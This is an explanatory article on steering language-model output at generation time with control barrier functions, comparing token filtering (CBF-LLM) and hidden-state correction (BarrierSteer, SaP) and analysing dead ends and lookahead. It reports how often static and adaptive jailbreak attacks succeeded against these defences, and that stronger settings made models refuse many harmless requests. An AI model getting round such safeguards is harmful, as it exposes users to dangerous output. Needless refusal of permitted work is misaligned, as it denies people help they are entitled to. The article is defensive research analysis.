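# One-step barrier corrections and lookahead control in language generation

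## Text generation as a process that can be controlled

One-step barrier correction and lookahead control are two ways to keep a language model's output acceptable by intervening during generation, without changing the model's trained parameters. A one-step correction checks the immediate result of each new word or word fragment against a safety score and makes the smallest change that keeps the score acceptable. Lookahead control also considers where the text is likely to go afterwards. Engineers developed most of the mathematics for vehicles and robots, and *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) compares steering a model away from undesirable text to steering a car away from an obstacle.

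### From a prefix to the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model takes the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by taking the exponential of each number and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so every probability is positive and they add up to one. Dividing the numbers by a "temperature" before applying softmax makes the distribution sharper if the temperature is below one and flatter if it is above one.

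A selection rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The program appends the chosen token to the prefix, and the model computes a new distribution from the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

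Suppose the prefix is "It is a" and the next token is "nice" with probability 0.5, "long" with probability 0.3 or "terrible" with probability 0.2. Choosing "terrible" instead of "nice" can change every distribution the model computes afterwards, because each one depends on the whole prefix. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. A safety method that acts on single tokens therefore also affects the probabilities of whole texts, even if its designers don't calculate that effect.

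Control methods usually can't look ahead exactly because there are too many possible continuations. With 30 candidate tokens at each step, there are about 590 trillion possible ten-token continuations. This is the main reason for checking only the next token.

### State, input and transition

Control theory describes a changing system with three ingredients. The state is whatever one needs to know about the system now in order to work out what it can do next. The control input is what the controller can change. The transition is the rule that produces the next state from the current state, the input and any random disturbance:

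x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, ω_k)

Here x_k is the state at step k, u_k is the control input, and ω_k is the disturbance. For text, the natural state is the prefix, a step is one token, and the disturbance is the randomness in sampling. Under greedy decoding there is no disturbance.

The control input can be defined in more than one way. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), who wanted to study prompting, treat the input as a token. At each step, the controller either writes a token of its own or leaves the position to the model. They note that this system is odd compared with a physical one because its states and time steps are discrete, its state gets longer at every step, and each position holds either the controller's token or the model's, whereas in most engineered systems the input and the internal dynamics act together. Miyaoka and Inoue instead put the controller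 between the selection rule and the base model, which is the language model before any safety method changes its choices. The controller takes the base model's distribution P and passes on an altered distribution Q. The selection rule then samples from Q as it would have from P.

Other methods act inside the network. Most current language models are transformers, which compute a vector of activations, called a hidden state, for each token of the prefix at each layer. A controller can add a small vector to a hidden state, and the later layers then compute from the altered state.

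Karnik and Bansal (2025) note in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* that a language model's exact internal state, in the control-theoretic sense, would be its key–value cache, which stores the intermediate results for all earlier tokens that the model uses to compute the next one. But the cache grows with the text and is too large for their analysis. They instead use the last token's vector at a single layer, which has a fixed size. Assuming greedy decoding, they write the controlled transition as z_{t+1} = f(z_t + u_t), where z_t is the hidden state and u_t is the added vector. Replacing the cache with this vector makes the system only partly observable, because two prefixes could have similar last-token vectors but different caches, and so continue differently. In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) also work with single hidden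 states, on the grounds that a token's vector carries information about the query and the response so far. They treat the step from one vector to the next as random.

"Time" in these papers nearly always means the number of tokens. One exception is *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which treats the depth of the network as continuous time and follows the vectors through the layers. Its model omits sampling, and the researchers state that their guarantees apply to the mathematical model and the safety score, not to the behaviour of a deployed language model.

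### Safe sets and the barrier rule

The controller needs a definition of "acceptable", usually a score h(x) that is zero or more for acceptable states and negative for the rest. The safe set is all x with h(x) ≥ 0. Miyaoka and Inoue wanted to generate positive text, so they built their score from a sentiment classifier that gives the probabilities that a text is positive, neutral or negative. Their h is the positive probability minus the larger of the other two. A text at 0.7 positive, 0.2 neutral and 0.1 negative scores 0.5, and one at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 scores −0.3.

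Control engineers often mean something stricter by "safe set". *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial by Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), uses "constraint set" for the states that are acceptable in themselves. It reserves "safe set" for a subset of these states from which some sequence of inputs can keep the system in that subset indefinitely. Its running example is a car on a race track. A car one metre from the edge is on the track at any speed, but if it is going fast enough, no braking or turning will keep it there. In the tutorial's calculations, the largest safe set shrinks inward from the track's edge as speed increases. The papers on language models mostly use the looser sense, in which any text with h(x) ≥ 0 belongs to the safe set, whatever may follow it.

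The desired property is forward invariance. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside it at every later step. Forward invariance depends on both the system and its controller, so a set can be forward invariant with a filter in place but not without it.

The discrete-time barrier rule is a way to get forward invariance by checking one step at a time. In the form that Miyaoka and Inoue use, it requires

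h(x_{k+1}) ≥ γ h(x_k), with γ between 0 and 1.

A token is admissible if appending it satisfies this inequality. The parameter γ is the fraction of the current score that has to survive the step. Starting from a score of 0.8, the lowest permitted scores are these:

| γ | after one step | after two steps | after three steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
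| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

With γ = 0, the rule only checks that the next text is acceptable, so the score may fall from 0.8 to 0 in a single token. With γ = 0.5, the rule rejects a token that takes the score from 0.8 to 0.3, because the fall is too steep even though 0.3 is well inside the safe set. With γ = 1, the score may never fall. The rule sets only a lower limit, so the score can rise at any step.

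Forward invariance follows from applying the rule repeatedly. If the rule holds at every step, then h(x_1) ≥ γ h(x_0), h(x_2) ≥ γ h(x_1) ≥ γ² h(x_0), and after k steps h(x_k) ≥ γ^k h(x_0). If the starting score is zero or more, the right-hand side is too, so the score never becomes negative. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023), a paper on robust control, gives this proof for a more general family of rules and adds a result about starting outside the safe set. When h is negative and γ is less than one, the lower bound on the score rises towards zero with each step. For example, with γ = 0.5, a score of −0.8 must be followed by a score of at least −0.4. The system approaches the safe set in the limit, but it need not reach it within any fixed number of steps.

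In the control literature, γ can have the opposite effect from the one in the table above. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), for instance, writes the rule as h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x_k), so a small γ is cautious and a large one is permissive.

The proof is valid, but it assumes that the controller can always satisfy the rule. Wang and colleagues make this part of their definition, so h is a discrete-time barrier function only if, for every state in the safe set, some available input satisfies the inequality. An engineer can try to prove this for a car with known dynamics, but a text classifier with a threshold comes with no such proof.

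The other assumption is that h measures the intended property. Miyaoka and Inoue note that their classifier was trained on whole texts and may be inaccurate on fragments such as "It is a", which it has to score during generation. Tran and colleagues, who learn their barrier functions from labelled examples, likewise say their guarantees hold only if the learned functions capture the intended safety property. Forward invariance of {h ≥ 0} guarantees only that h stays nonnegative, so if h gives a harmful text a positive score, the rule will allow that text every time.

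### How far a correction departs from the base model

A filter could satisfy almost any safety score by forcing the model to repeat one harmless sentence. To rule this out, methods try to stay close to the base model, and the standard measure of closeness between two probability distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a changed distribution Q and the base model's distribution P over the next token t, it is

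D_KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ_t Q(t) log( Q(t) / P(t) ).

This is the logarithm of the ratio of a token's probability under Q to its probability under P, averaged over tokens drawn from Q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping Q and P generally changes the value.

In the earlier three-token example, suppose a filter forbids "terrible". Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one gives "nice" 0.625 and "long" 0.375. Each has grown by a factor of 1.25, so the divergence is log 1.25, or about 0.22 with natural logarithms. If the filter forbade "nice" instead, the divergence would be log 2, about 0.69. In general, removing tokens with a combined probability of m and rescaling the others gives a divergence of −log(1 − m). This is small when the forbidden tokens were improbable under the base model and large when the base model had put most of its probability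 on them. At m = 0.99, it is about 4.6.

*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) notes that the expected sum of the per-token divergences equals the divergence between the two distributions over whole texts, provided that both calculations use the same texts, including their endings, and matching token probabilities. For example, if a filter causes a divergence of 0.22 at each of ten tokens, the divergence over whole texts is 2.2. A designer can therefore set a limit for the whole text and track the divergence token by token.

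KL divergence does not measure harm, though. Raising the probability of a slur from 0.001 to 0.01, while scaling everything else down slightly, gives a divergence of only about 0.014, far less than removing "terrible" did. Staying close to the base model helps preserve fluency and usefulness, but safety has to come from the score. Methods that alter hidden states need a different measure of closeness because their input is a vector. Tran and colleagues minimise the squared distance between the corrected movement of the hidden state and the original one, and Karnik and Bansal limit the added vector to a fixed maximum length.

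### Looking past the next token

Three more terms describe methods that look further ahead. A value function scores a prefix or hidden state by how the text is predicted to turn out. A rollout is a trial continuation generated to see where a choice leads. The horizon is the number of future tokens a method takes into account, so a one-step correction has a horizon of one.

There are different ways to measure how a text turns out. Karnik and Bansal use the worst score the text will reach within the horizon. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) uses the expected future reward, an average over possible continuations. The two measures can differ. If a text scores 0.6 now and then 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3 over the next three tokens, its worst-case value is −0.1, but its reward is 0.3 if the reward depends only on the final score. The worst-case value is more suitable when the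 concern is a single dangerous instruction in the middle of an otherwise helpful answer.

So can a rule that checks only the next step keep a whole text safe? In principle it can, if the score it checks is the right one. Wang and colleagues give an equation that a worst-case value function V with an unlimited horizon has to satisfy:

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u V(f(x, u)) }

Here ℓ(x) is the score of the present state and the maximum runs over the available inputs. The value of a state is its present score or the best value reachable in one step, whichever is lower. If V(x) is zero or more, the present state is acceptable and at least one input leads to another state with a value of zero or more, from which the same holds. A controller that checked only the next value of V would therefore never run out of acceptable moves. For text, the available inputs are the tokens the filter could allow.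 Computing V exactly would mean covering the enormous tree of possible continuations, so in practice designers estimate V or do not use it. A filter that applies the barrier rule to an ordinary classifier score, without using V, can keep the whole text safe only if there is an admissible token at every later step. A prefix with a good score may still be a dead end, from which every allowed continuation becomes unsafe.

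## How one-step barrier corrections work

One-step corrections differ in what they change. *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) changes the probabilities of the next token, while BarrierSteer (Tran et al.) changes a hidden state.

### Filtering the next token

The CBF-LLM filter applies the barrier rule to possible next tokens. After the base model computes its distribution P, the filter sorts the tokens from most to least probable and works down the list. It appends each token to the current text and runs a classifier on the result. If the new score is below γ times the current one, the filter sets the token's probability to zero. Once it has found 30 admissible tokens, it divides their probabilities by their sum, and the selection rule samples from the resulting distribution.

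Take the prefix "It is a" again, and suppose it has a score of 0.4. With invented scores for the three candidate texts, the filter would do the following:

| Next token | Probability under the base model | Score of the new text | Probability with γ = 0 | Probability with γ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nice | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.625 | 1 |
| long | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.375 | 0 |
| terrible | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

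With γ = 0, the filter is a plain blocklist and removes only "terrible". With γ = 0.5, the new score must be at least 0.2, so the filter also removes "long".

Miyaoka and Inoue want this extra caution because it removes tokens that "give the conversation a dubious tone". But it can also remove the start of a good sentence. Their example is "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which looks negative until the second half, so their 2025 paper adds a version that scores several tokens at once.

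The filter needs the base model's probabilities and a classifier, but no access to the model's parameters. An operator can switch the filter off while fixing a fault in the classifier, or add a second filter, such as one for readability, that each token must also pass.

### Why rescaling is the smallest change

Many distributions would satisfy the rule. The filter could give all its probability to the best-scoring token, or divide it equally among the admissible ones. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that setting the failing tokens' probabilities to zero and rescaling the others gives the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from P.

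To see why, let A be the set of admissible tokens, P(A) their combined probability under the base model, and P_A the rescaled distribution, so that P_A(t) = P(t)/P(A) for each token in A. Any distribution Q that satisfies the rule puts all its probability on A. Substituting P(t) = P(A) P_A(t) into the definition of KL divergence gives

D_KL(Q ‖ P) = D_KL(Q ‖ P_A) − log P(A).

The last term doesn't depend on Q. The other term is never negative and equals zero only when Q = P_A, so P_A is the unique minimizer. The published proof reaches the same result by using a Lagrange multiplier to show that, at the minimum, the ratio Q(t)/P(t) must be the same for every admissible token.

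In the example with γ = 0, rescaling gives a divergence of 0.22. Splitting the probability equally between "nice" and "long" gives 0.26, and putting it all on "nice" gives 0.69. Rescaling keeps the base model's five-to-three ratio between the probabilities of "nice" and "long".

The program stops after finding 30 admissible tokens. If there are more, it discards those too, which makes the divergence somewhat larger than the theoretical minimum. The proof also covers only a single step. The correction minimises the change to the next token given the current text, without considering which choice would require less intervention later.

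Miyaoka and Inoue also mention a looser version, in which the chosen token only has to satisfy the rule with a set probability. That would allow smaller changes to P, but the argument for forward invariance depends on the rule holding at every step.

### What the filter did to the generated text

The 2024 experiment generated 100 samples of up to 30 new tokens from one opening, "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but". The base model was Llama 3 8B, and the sentiment classifier was a version of RoBERTa, a smaller language model. In this paper, Miyaoka and Inoue write the rule with a parameter α equal to 1 − γ. Their settings correspond to γ values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0, where 0 is the blocklist.

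The blocklist rejected an average of about 210 tokens per text, compared with 138 for γ = 0.2 and 162 for γ = 0.7. The plotted scores suggest why the two stricter settings rejected fewer tokens. Under the blocklist, the text often drifted close to a score of zero, where many possible next tokens would push it below zero. The stricter settings kept the score further from zero, so fewer tokens would have pushed it below.

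One of Miyaoka and Inoue's blocklist samples includes the line "The world is too great and your work is too tiny," addressed to an aspiring researcher, although they describe all the filtered texts as positive. The classifier must have given that text a nonnegative score at every token, or the filter would have blocked it.

The 2025 experiment was broader and included a separate judge. Miyaoka and Inoue took 50 five-token openings from Reddit posts and again generated up to 30 new tokens with Llama 3 8B, at a temperature of one. They chose openings that the classifier scored as positive but that unfiltered Llama 3 had given a negative-scoring continuation. These openings are therefore harder than average, so the results don't show how often the filter would matter for ordinary text.

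GPT-5-mini graded the finished texts for positiveness and naturalness on a scale from 0 to 10, which the researchers divided by ten:

| Setting | Rejected tokens per text | Positiveness | Naturalness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 0 | 0.242 | 0.375 |
| γ = 0 | 368 | 0.368 | 0.358 |
| γ = 0.2 | 299 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| γ = 0.4 | 469 | 0.363 | 0.364 |
| γ = 0.6 | 335 | 0.350 | 0.347 |
| γ = 0.8 | 575 | 0.385 | 0.327 |
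| γ = 1 | about 10,500 | 0.660 | 0.324 |

For every γ below 1, the filter raised positiveness by 0.11 to 0.14, or a little more than one point on the original ten-point scale. The gain was modest given that the filter kept the classifier's score nonnegative throughout. GPT-5-mini still rated these texts below four out of ten on average, so it and the classifier evidently measure positiveness differently.

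In the paper's formula, γ = 0 is equivalent to a blocklist, and γ = 1 forbids any fall in the score. The paper's text mistakenly equates γ = 1 with a blocklist. The 2024 paper correctly identified the blocklist with α = 1, so the error may have come from the change of notation.

Miyaoka and Inoue recommend a value between 0 and 1 over γ = 1, and the table supports this, but it doesn't show much benefit over the blocklist (γ = 0). Settings of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 all scored slightly lower than the blocklist on positiveness, and 0.8 scored only 0.017 higher. The earlier finding about rejected tokens held only in part, since γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8 led to more rejections than the blocklist. Differences this small may well be noise, since the test used 50 openings and no measure of spread was reported.

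Only γ = 1 had a large effect. At that setting, the method rejected about 350 candidates for every token it generated, compared with 10 to 20 at the other settings, and the text became strange. One continuation of "I agree with you on" ended in "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa". The sentiment classifier was trained on Twitter posts, which may be why hashtags reliably kept raising the score.

### Learning a barrier on hidden states

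CBF-LLM intervenes only once there is text to score. BarrierSteer scores the hidden state at one layer partway through the network (layer 20 in these experiments) and changes it if necessary. It doesn't check which tokens come out.

The barrier functions are small neural networks that take a hidden state and return a number. To train them, Tran and colleagues collected responses to harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark that includes methods for getting models to comply. A separate classifier labelled each complete response as safe or unsafe. The researchers then ran the base model over each response and saved the hidden state at every token.

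In training, every hidden state from a response gets the label of the full response, so even a harmless opening such as "Here is" is labeled unsafe if the response is unsafe. Because the hidden states also reflect the user's request, the barrier can learn signs that a response will become unsafe, as well as signs that it already is.

This labelling turns a few hundred requests into a dataset of about 2.75 million hidden states for each base model. About 54% of the states from Ministral-8B were unsafe, compared with about 4% of those from Llama-2-7B, which complied with fewer of the requests.

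BarrierSteer normally uses four barrier functions, b_1 to b_4. A safe hidden state should have a value of zero or more on all four, while an unsafe one should have a value of −ε or less on at least one, where ε is a chosen margin. The training penalties are

safe state: Σ_k max(0, −b_k(h))

unsafe state: max(0, min_k b_k(h) + ε).

For example, a safe state with values 0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 has a penalty of 0.1, all of it from the second barrier. An unsafe state has no penalty once its lowest value is at or below −ε, whatever the other three are. Different barriers can therefore cover different parts of the unsafe region without anyone assigning those parts in advance.

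### Correcting the hidden state

Let h_{t−1} and h_t be the hidden states at the previous and current tokens. The base model's own movement is v = h_t − h_{t−1}. If any barrier is negative at h_t, BarrierSteer looks for a replacement movement u that is as close as possible to v:

minimise ‖u − v‖² subject to ∇b_k(h_t)·u + α b_k(h_t) ≥ 0 for every k.

Here ∇b_k is the gradient, which points in the direction in which the barrier value rises fastest, and the new hidden state is h_{t−1} + u. The problem is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. Each constraint is a local version of the barrier rule, in which ∇b_k·u estimates the change in the barrier value.

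Solving a quadratic program at every token would be wasteful, so the default version first merges the barriers into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) log Σ_k exp(−κ b_k(h)).

This is a smooth substitute for the lowest barrier value and never exceeds it, so if B is zero or more, every individual barrier is too. The constant κ sets how closely B follows the lowest value. For two barriers at 0.5 and 0.1, B is almost exactly 0.1 when κ = 100 but −0.41 when κ = 1. A small κ therefore makes the merged barrier stricter than either original.

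With one barrier, the quadratic program has a solution that can be written down directly. Writing g for ∇B(h_t),

u = v + λg, where λ = max(0, −(g·v + αB(h_t))) / ‖g‖².

The term g·v + αB(h_t) determines whether the original movement satisfies the constraint. If it does, λ is zero and the method leaves the hidden state unchanged. Otherwise, the method adds just enough of g to satisfy the constraint. It makes at most one update per token.

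For example, suppose B is linear and α = 0.1. If the previous state had a value of 0.3 and the current one has −0.2, the update cancels the whole fall and raises the current value to 0.32. But if both values are −1, the update only raises the current one to −0.9. The constraint applies to the change since the previous token, so a state that has been outside the safe set for a while returns slowly.

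The parameter α also has a different practical effect in BarrierSteer than in CBF-LLM. In the 2024 version of CBF-LLM, raising α loosened the rule by letting the score fall faster inside the safe set. BarrierSteer acts only when a barrier is negative, so it doesn't restrict how fast the value may fall while every barrier is still nonnegative. When it does act, a larger α requires a faster return toward the safe set.

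Other methods use flat boundaries instead of the curved ones that a neural network can learn. Cheng and colleagues (2024) apply linear steering at each layer. If a linear score w·h + c is below zero by d, the smallest correction that raises it to zero moves h by d/‖w‖ in the direction of w, and computing this correction requires no search.

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) introduces SaP, a method that learns a polytope, a region enclosed by several flat boundaries, in a learned feature space. SaP then searches for the closest hidden state that lies inside the polytope. It lowered the average success rate of nine attacks on Ministral-8B from 55.8% to 3.3%, but the researchers saw incoherent text under many attacks.

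### What the BarrierSteer theorem establishes

Tran and colleagues prove that their update satisfies the merged constraint and derive two consequences. If the hidden state is in the learned safe set, B after the update is at least e^{−α} times its previous value, so it stays nonnegative. They call this local forward invariance. If the state is outside the set, the violation shrinks to at most e^{−α} times its previous size.

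Both results depend on a one-step approximation. The proof treats the hidden state as moving smoothly under the chosen u and assumes that the difference between two successive states describes this movement well near the current point. The next hidden state actually depends on which token the model samples and on everything the network then computes from the longer text. The researchers state that they use the difference to define local dynamics and "not to predict the full future trajectory", which is why they re-evaluate the barriers at each token.

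The BarrierSteer paper also states that the updated state may still be outside the safe set after one step. At the recommended strengths, the guaranteed reduction in the violation is only about 1% per token with α = 0.01 and about 10% with α = 0.1, assuming that the approximation holds. Even if the learned barriers are accurate, the later layers may produce harmful text from a state inside the learned set. The evidence for BarrierSteer therefore has to come mostly from its experimental results.

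### How well BarrierSteer resisted attacks

Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on 320 kinds of harmful request and tested them on 80 others. The static attacks used the same nine methods in training and testing, so this part of the experiment measures how well the barriers handle new requests delivered in familiar ways. An adaptive attack, which the researchers kept out of training, instead searched for prompts that worked while the defence was running. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

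| Model | Static: base model | Static: SaP | Static: BarrierSteer | Adaptive: base model | Adaptive: SaP | Adaptive: BarrierSteer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 53.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 24.8 |

Against static attacks, BarrierSteer did very well on all four models. SaP did much worse on Ministral-8B than it did in its own paper. Tran and colleagues used a stricter test for both methods and note that some earlier tests included harmful requests that had also appeared in training.

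Results against adaptive attacks varied much more between models. BarrierSteer stopped nearly all of these attacks on Llama-2-7B but fewer than half on Gemma-2-9B, where no static attack had succeeded. The Gemma figure also has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across training runs. A defence that stops every known attack in a test can still fail against many attacks adapted to it.

Some training runs were also unreliable, which the averages don't show. On Ministral-8B, AutoDAN, a static method, succeeded 6.5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14.53 percentage points. Four runs at 0% and one at 32.5% would give exactly these figures.

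The paper gives α = 0.01 as the setting for its main results, but only the Qwen row matches the entries for that value in the paper's own comparison of strengths. The rows for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match the entries for α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, slightly more than with no defence, and 61% of the time on Ministral. At α = 0.1, it succeeded only 13% of the time on Qwen, but Qwen then refused 60% of the harmless requests in the XSTest benchmark, up from 28% without the defence.

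The results in the table therefore don't come from a single setting, and someone using the method would have to tune it for each model. The margin for error can be narrow. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 on Ministral increased its average refusal rate on harmless requests from 21% to 68% and reduced its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, from 63% to 10%.

At the settings in the main table, the side effects were mostly small. Refusals of harmless requests rose by between 0.6 and 4 percentage points, and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than two points. Tran and colleagues conclude that BarrierSteer preserves the usefulness of the base model. They don't discuss one exception, Qwen, whose GSM8K accuracy fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. It was also 13.0% with α = 0.001, the weakest setting they tried, so a gentler correction wouldn't have solved the problem.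 SaP caused a similar drop.

To test whether the benefit comes from the barrier correction itself or whether any intervention would work with a good detector, the researchers used the learned barriers on Gemma only to trigger two simpler methods. Adding a fixed vector to the hidden state when triggered reduced the success rate of static attacks from 19.5% to 18.2%, and removing a fixed direction reduced it to 12.5%. The full method reduced it to zero. This is good evidence that the direction and size of the correction matter, at least for attacks of the kind used in training.

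A final experiment merged 14 barriers, each trained on Qwen for one category of harm, such as fraud or hate speech. The test prompts covered all 14 categories, and the original model gave harmful responses to 22.8% of them. A single barrier, though trained on only one category, reduced this to 4.7% on average, and the merged barrier reduced it to 0.9%.

That last figure depends heavily on κ, which the researchers set to 0.01. With κ = 50, the merged barrier left 7.6% of responses harmful, worse than the average single barrier. Tran and colleagues explain that a small κ takes more categories into account. Another possible explanation, based on the formula for B, is that the correction, whenever triggered, is far stronger than any one barrier would require. With κ = 0.01, B is about −264 when all 14 barriers are exactly at zero.

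A correction that strong could make a model less harmful just by disrupting its answers. The researchers report no refusal or accuracy scores for the merged barriers, so the experiment can't rule this out. The experiment used α = 1, the same strength that made Qwen refuse 77% of harmless requests in the HarmBench experiments.

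## When a one-step correction comes too late

CBF-LLM and BarrierSteer evaluate each step only by its immediate result, so they can enter a state that is still safe but from which they can no longer avoid the unsafe set. To prevent this, a controller has to avoid such states as well as the unsafe set itself.

### A barrier based on distance alone

Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². Under full braking it takes four seconds to stop, at an average speed of 10 m/s, so it covers 40 m. If the car is still travelling at 20 m/s when it is 30 m from the wall, a crash is already certain, even though the car is undamaged and a barrier function equal to the distance has a value of 30, well above zero.

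If the controller applies the barrier rule ten times a second with γ = 0.5, the car covers 2 m between checks. The rule allows the car to use up half the remaining distance each time, so the filter does nothing until the wall is less than 4 m away. Full braking would then shorten the next 2 m by only a few centimetres, so no input satisfies the rule. A car that starts to brake 4 m from the wall hits it at about 19 m/s.

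A better barrier function takes speed into account:

h = d − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and a is the strongest braking. The second term is the stopping distance, so h is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. At 20 m/s, h is 20 m when the wall is 60 m away, zero at 40 m and −10 m at 30 m. Full braking reduces d and the stopping distance equally, so the controller can always keep h from falling further.

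To write down this function, an engineer has to know how the car moves and how strong its brakes are. An ordinary text classifier has no term like v²/(2a). It scores the words already there, and it isn't trained to measure how hard it would be to redirect the text.

### What the barrier theorem assumes

The proof of forward invariance assumes that the controller can always satisfy the barrier rule. Miyaoka and Inoue include this condition when they review barrier functions for physical systems, but they only require their text score to separate desirable texts from undesirable ones.

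Their published procedure also has no instruction for handling fewer than the 30 admissible tokens it looks for. If only 29 tokens passed, the search would reach the end of the vocabulary and fail. A programmer could easily let the filter use a shorter list, but would still have to decide what happens when the list is empty.

The missing property is recursive feasibility, which means that an allowed choice now always leaves an allowed choice at the next step. One can define it by working backwards from the safe set, F₀. F₁ contains the safe texts with at least one admissible next token, F₂ contains the safe texts with an admissible next token that leads to a text in F₁, and so on. A text in Fₙ can continue for at least n more tokens without breaking the rule.

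A one-step filter checks only that the next text is in F₀, the set of admissible texts. A filter with a horizon of n also requires the next text to be in Fₙ₋₁. A text that belongs to every Fₙ can be continued for any number of tokens, while a text that is in F₀ but not in some later Fₙ is a dead end.

### A dead end behind a good score

Consider an invented example in which the starting text scores 0.8 and γ = 0.5. The base model can choose token A or token B, and the scores then develop as follows:

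| First token | Probability | Score after one token | After two tokens | After three tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | negative, whatever the token |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The first token must leave a score of at least 0.4. Both A and B do, so the filter leaves their probabilities unchanged and 70% of runs begin with A. After A, the second token must leave a score of at least 0.3, and it leaves 0.4. The third token must then leave a score of at least 0.2, but every candidate makes the score negative, so the filter has no admissible token even though it followed its rule correctly at each step. This problem does not occur in runs that begin with B.

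Looking two tokens ahead from the start wouldn't help. The scores would be 0.6 and 0.4 after A, and 0.5 and 0.4 after B, so A would look at least as good as B at both steps. Looking three tokens ahead would reveal the negative scores, and the filter could reject A. Looking two tokens ahead again after choosing A would also reveal them, but A would already be in the text. The horizon has to extend from the last choice that can avoid the dead end to the point where the scores become negative. That distance is three tokens here, but it could be much longer in a real answer.

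Avoiding the dead end also requires a large change at the start. Removing A and giving all the probability to B produces a KL divergence of −log 0.3, or about 1.2. The one-step filter makes smaller corrections only because it postpones the problem, leaving the first two tokens unchanged.

### Whether the harm is unavoidable

Whether a text is a dead end depends on what the controller can do next. A language model can usually end its answer, refuse to go on or change the subject, even halfway through a sentence, whereas a car with weak brakes may be unable to stop in time.

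An end token that is always available and leaves the score unchanged would even give recursive feasibility. If the score is zero or more, it is at least γ times itself, so the end token always satisfies the barrier rule. In the example, the runs that begin with A would stop after two tokens with a score of 0.4. The filter's guarantee about the score would hold, but 70% of users would get an unfinished answer.

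Stopping also leaves the existing tokens in place. If an answer already contains the dangerous part of a recipe and the classifier didn't flag it, stopping won't undo the harm. Some systems can delete tokens and try again, but that doesn't help much once a user has read them.

Methods that alter hidden states can instead make a larger correction. If the score has a nonzero gradient and the correction can be any size, a large enough vector can satisfy a single linearised barrier constraint. In practice, designers have to limit the correction, because a hidden state far from those the model normally produces may lead to nonsense. Suppose the gradient has length 0.5 and the score has to rise by 0.3. The correction then needs a length of at least 0.6. With a limit of 0.4, it can raise the score by only 0.2. A correction of any size also leaves the earlier tokens in the prefix, where they continue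 to influence what the model writes.

Whether a state is a dead end also depends on how the system is assumed to act afterwards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that safety methods become too conservative when they judge a state by what the system would do while pursuing its usual task. Their method instead judges it by the safest behaviour available. For a language model, an opening such as "Sure, here is how to" might nearly always lead to harm if the base model continues as usual, yet a controller could still turn it into a refusal. The opening is a dead end only if the controller can't do this.

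### An empty list, a misread text or a ruined answer

A one-step correction can lead to three different failures, which need different remedies. In the example above, the list of admissible tokens ends up empty. The controller could have avoided this only by choosing differently earlier or by having a fallback such as the end token.

An empty list of allowed tokens may be rare when a filter can search the whole vocabulary, which is about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3. Even with γ = 1, Miyaoka and Inoue's filter could keep going, but in one case only by adding hashtags, which ruined the answer.

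A large KL divergence can give some warning of this, but it doesn't prove the result will be bad, since a refusal may also be improbable under the base model.

The remaining failure is an inaccurate score for an unfinished text. A classifier may give a good score to a harmful answer because the harmful words haven't appeared yet. It may also give a bad score to a harmless one, as with the sentence that begins "You are clumsy" and ends as a compliment. If the classifier rejects every continuation that leads to the harmless ending, generation reaches a dead end even though an acceptable ending exists.

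Looking further ahead helps here if the classifier is more accurate on longer texts. If it would also misclassify the finished answer, the designer needs a better score, because planning with the old one would only lead the model more reliably to texts that the classifier wrongly accepts.

### Making the rule stricter

The simplest response to a late correction is to raise γ so that the filter acts earlier, and this can work for the car. With γ = 0.9, the distance-based filter first acts at 20 m, which is still too late. But with γ = 0.975, it first acts at about 80 m, twice the distance the car needs to stop, and brakes of 5 m/s² are just about strong enough.

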